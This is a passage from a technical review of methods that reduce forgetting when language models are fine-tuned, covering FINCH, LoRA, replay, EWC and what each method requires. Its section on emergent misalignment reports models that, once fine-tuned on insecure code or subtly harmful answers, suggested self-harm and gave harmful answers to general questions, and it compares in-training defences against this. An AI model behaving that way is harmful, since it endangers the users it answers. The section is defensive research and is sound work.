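The rule also makes other rows hard to compare. The team tested the L2 penalty at only one strength, which cut forgetting by 29 to 44% with almost no loss in new facts learned, and a stronger penalty might have done better. They chose the low learning rate by a different rule, taking the highest rate that kept forgetting under 2 points. The two rows therefore come from different parts of two trade-off curves, and neither method is clearly ahead.

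FINCH changes only the learning rate. Prashant and colleagues show that one step of plain gradient descent at learning rate η, on a batch with loss L, raises the loss on old data by at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants of the network. The square root appears because the gradient depends on the gap between the model's probabilities and the target's, and that gap is at most √(2L). To keep the main term constant, FINCH sets η in proportion to 1/√L, using a running average of recent losses and a cap. When the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold.

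Across three tasks and both models, ordinary fine-tuning lost 61.9 points in total and FINCH lost 3.9. On Qwen3-4B, training on the invented authors also lowered TruthfulQA accuracy by 13.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning, 12.0 with the L2 penalty, 16.4 with LoRA and 2.6 with FINCH.

The bound doesn't establish why FINCH works. It is only an upper limit, and it applies to plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW, which already divides out most of the gradient's size. With AdamW, the schedule mainly makes the early steps smaller. A long warm-up might do much the same, but the other methods had a warm-up of only 5% of training. Still, the result suggests that in any comparison here, a better learning-rate schedule may reduce forgetting more than the method being tested.

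### LoRA's changing rank

The comparisons don't support relying on LoRA alone to limit forgetting, though developers often hope it will be enough because it needs no old data and no penalty. In the table above, it reduced forgetting moderately. In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment on new facts, LoRA at rank 64 learned the new facts as well as ordinary fine-tuning did and kept 83.4% of the old ones, about as many as EWC and far fewer than their KL method.

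*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) compared full fine-tuning with LoRA by training Qwen2.5 on material drawn from official clinical guidelines and testing it on five unrelated benchmarks. With the smaller training set, the average score on those benchmarks fell by 1.9 points after full fine-tuning and by 6.0 after LoRA, and the LoRA model also learned less medicine.

A low rank limits the directions in which LoRA can change each weight matrix, but not how far the matrix moves in them, so a run with a high learning rate can still drift a long way. The rank needed for learning also depends on which layers have adapters. In the OpenLLaMA study, a model with adapters only in the feed-forward layers needed rank 512 to reach a reasonable reward, while rank 16 was enough when the attention layers had them too.

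### Replay against elastic weight consolidation

Replay and EWC both use old data to determine which changes to resist. Replay measures the old loss throughout training, whereas EWC relies on importance values measured at θ₀, which may no longer describe the model once the weights have moved far.

*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* tested both methods on the same models, though to answer another question. It compares models pretrained with AdamW and with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each update to a weight matrix equally large in every direction. Muon gives a lower pretraining loss, but once the pretraining dataset is large enough, the AdamW models have the better trade-off between learning and forgetting after fine-tuning. The appendix reports tests of whether this reversal persists when fine-tuning includes a restraint on drift.

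The team fine-tuned each model on 20 million tokens of instructions, school maths, advanced maths or music. For replay, they replaced 10, 20 or 30% of those tokens with general web text like that used in pretraining. For EWC, they measured each weight's importance on the same kind of text and tried four penalty strengths. They repeated both methods across a range of learning rates, then pooled the results from all replay percentages into one trade-off curve and those from all penalty strengths into another.

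Replay and EWC both reduced forgetting, but neither removed the difference between the optimisers. For models of 60 million parameters without either restraint, the AdamW versions moved ahead on the instruction and advanced maths datasets at 80 pretraining tokens per parameter. Adding a restraint could delay that point to 320. At the largest pretraining budgets, AdamW was ahead on all four datasets with replay, and with EWC the only exception was advanced maths at 2,560 tokens per parameter.

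The appendix's pooled curves compare optimisers within each method, and it doesn't rank replay against EWC. It also shows that two models with similar pretraining losses can forget different amounts under the same method, so a ranking of methods from one base model may not carry over to another.

*From Weights to Features* (2026) gives a more direct comparison, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its method penalises changes in a model's internal features and was tested with and without stored examples. On a measure of how well the model kept what it had learned, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.92, EWC scored 0.973, and the version with stored examples scored about the same as EWC. But the model learned new tasks least well with EWC, so EWC's overall score was only 0.008 above that of ordinary fine-tuning. The best overall scores were 0.601, for the version with stored examples, and 0.602, for O-LoRA,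 which keeps each task's low-rank update at right angles to the earlier ones. Llama forgot little even with ordinary fine-tuning, which limited how much the methods could differ.

Plain fine-tuning caused more forgetting in the translation study by Scholz and colleagues. Replay preserved the control skills that were mostly lost with EWC, at least when the wording matched.

Replay can still lower scores on the new task by more than it recovers on older ones. In the Brazilian healthcare study, half the training text was general English web text, used as a stand-in for Qwen's own data. With the smaller training set, this recovered 0.5 of the 1.9 points lost on the older benchmarks but lowered the scores on the two medical tests by 5.8 and 0.7 points. With the larger set, it recovered only about 0.1 of 4.7 points and lowered the medical scores by 1.9 and 6.3. The source of the text may be the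 reason, since Marek and colleagues found that another model's pretraining text could even increase forgetting under next-token training. EWC also depends on old data, but a poor sample distorts the estimates of each weight's importance without giving the model new text to imitate.

### Emergent misalignment

The drift described so far is a loss of skill. Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly on subjects far from its fine-tuning data, a problem researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned a model to write code with hidden security flaws and it began to suggest self-harm in answer to everyday questions. One partial explanation is that the model forgets its earlier safety training.

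Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, looked for a restraint that a company could apply when customers fine-tune its models. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. Another model then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to 24 general questions and to new questions in the subject it was trained on.

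A good restraint should stop the general harm and still let the model learn what the data teach. The team therefore counts harmful answers in the trained subject as a sign of successful learning, though nobody would want that particular lesson. They compared:

- a KL penalty toward the initial model, computed on the fine-tuning data
- LDIFS, which penalises the squared distance between the two models' internal states at every fifth layer
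- interleaving, which mixes in ordinary helpful conversations and so works like replay.

The table averages the four subjects. All interleaving rows add 5% extra data.

| Restraint | Harmful answers to general questions (%) | Incoherent answers to general questions (%) | Harmful answers in the trained subject (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.03 | 10.7 | 3.7 | 34.4 |
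| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| LDIFS, λ = 1 | 18.8 | 17.8 | 36.0 |
| Random conversations | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Random prompts, initial model's answers | 2.4 | 12.9 | 37.2 |
| Selected conversations | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |

The KL penalty stopped the general harm only when it was strong enough to also block much of the learning. LDIFS had no effect, but this is weak evidence against the method. Its results barely changed between λ = 0.01 and λ = 1, so every strength tested was probably too low.

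#### How the selection works

The selected conversations did best because they were the ones a misaligned model would find hard to predict. Kaczér and colleagues first trained several misaligned models on other subjects. They then measured each conversation's loss under those models, L_mis, and under the aligned model, L_al, and scored it by

(L_mis − L_al)/(L_al + ε),

where the small constant ε stops a tiny L_al from inflating the score. If the average loss is 1.5 for the misaligned models and 1.0 for the aligned one, the score is about 0.5.

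Many ordinary conversations are about equally likely under aligned and misaligned models, so training on them does little to keep a model aligned. On a high-scoring conversation, becoming broadly misaligned raises the loss, so the gradient opposes that change. The fine-tuning examples keep their usual loss, so the model can still learn from them. A KL penalty on those examples opposes both intended and unintended changes.

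The score's top choices included many refusals, because misaligned models seldom refuse, and training on these refusals led to incoherent answers. With refusals included, training on the selected conversations left 2.3% of answers harmful, no better than training on random ones. Most of the score's advantage appeared only after the team filtered out replies with words such as "sorry" or "cannot" near the start.

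Selecting conversations also had a smaller advantage on a model with 32 billion parameters. With 5% extra data, random conversations reduced harmful answers from 30.3% without a restraint to 5.2%, and selected ones reduced them to 4.5%. When the initial model wrote the answers to random prompts, the rate was 5.1%, but only 1.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions were incoherent, against 7.7% with selected conversations. With 50% extra data, selection had a larger relative lead over random conversations (0.3% harmful answers against 1.0%). Each of these figures comes from one run.

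#### Learning harmless tasks

The team also tested whether the restraints hindered useful learning. One task was arithmetic with the symbols swapped, so that + might mean multiplication and 4 + 2 would equal 8. After ordinary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 30 to 38% on the three swapped versions. With selected conversations it scored 33 to 38%, and with LDIFS 29 to 38%. With the KL penalty at λ = 0.1 it scored 0, 1 and 0%, the same as before training.

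The loss formula doesn't fully explain such a complete failure. Suppose the initial model gives the right next token a probability of one in a million. Minimising the ordinary loss plus 0.1 times the reverse KL would still raise that probability to about 69%, and using the forward KL instead would raise it to 91%. Errors over several tokens would lower the score for a whole answer, but probably not to zero. The way the code scales the penalty, or the short training run, may explain the rest.

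On a more realistic task, the KL penalty did not lower the score. The model learned to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, by finding the answer in a passage. It scored 41.6% after ordinary fine-tuning, 44.6% with the KL penalty and 40.3% with selected conversations. The initial model had scored zero on this task too, but because the passages contained the answers, learning it may have required a smaller change to the model than learning new rules of arithmetic.

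In a reinforcement-learning test on school maths, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7% with no restraint, 87.7% with a KL penalty and 91.3% with 5% interleaved conversations. Another defence, persona vectors, adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal states during training, so that fitting the data doesn't require the weights to move that way. With this method, only 0.8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's general answers were harmful after supervised training, but accuracy in the maths test stayed at 66% or lower.

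Selection takes relatively little compute if a company fine-tunes many models. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 conversations for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 0.7 GPU-hours, compared with 80 GPU-hours for 100 fine-tuning runs. The estimate doesn't include training the misaligned models. The extra 5% of data adds about 5% to the compute for each run.

### What each method needs

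A method with a slightly worse trade-off curve may still be the only practical one for a team without old data or spare memory. The table lists what each method needs during training. All of them also need tests of old skills to choose a setting. The last column shows whether a trainer can change the method's own strength without retraining. It is limited to the method's own strength because any finished model can still be averaged with θ₀.

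| Method | Old data | Second model in memory | Extra training | Strength adjustable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty, fixed reference | No | Yes, unless LoRA can be switched off or the probabilities are stored | Reference model's predictions on each response | No |
| Replay, next-token loss | Yes, or text the initial model wrote | No | In proportion to the replayed text | No |
| Replay, KL loss | Contexts, which can come from the initial model | Yes, or stored probabilities | Replayed text, plus the initial model's predictions on it | No |
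| L2 penalty toward θ₀ | No | Only a copy of the weights, which never runs | Almost none | No |
| EWC | Yes, once before training | Only copies of the weights and their importance | One pass over a sample of old data | No |
| LoRA | No | No | None | Yes, by scaling the add-on |
| Final average with θ₀ | No | No | None | Yes |
| Merging several runs | No | No, unless the runs use a KL penalty | One full run per model | Yes |
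| Weight resets | No | Only stored weights, unless combined with a KL penalty | Steps to recover lost progress | No |
| Moving reference | No | Yes | Little for each update, but often more rounds | No |
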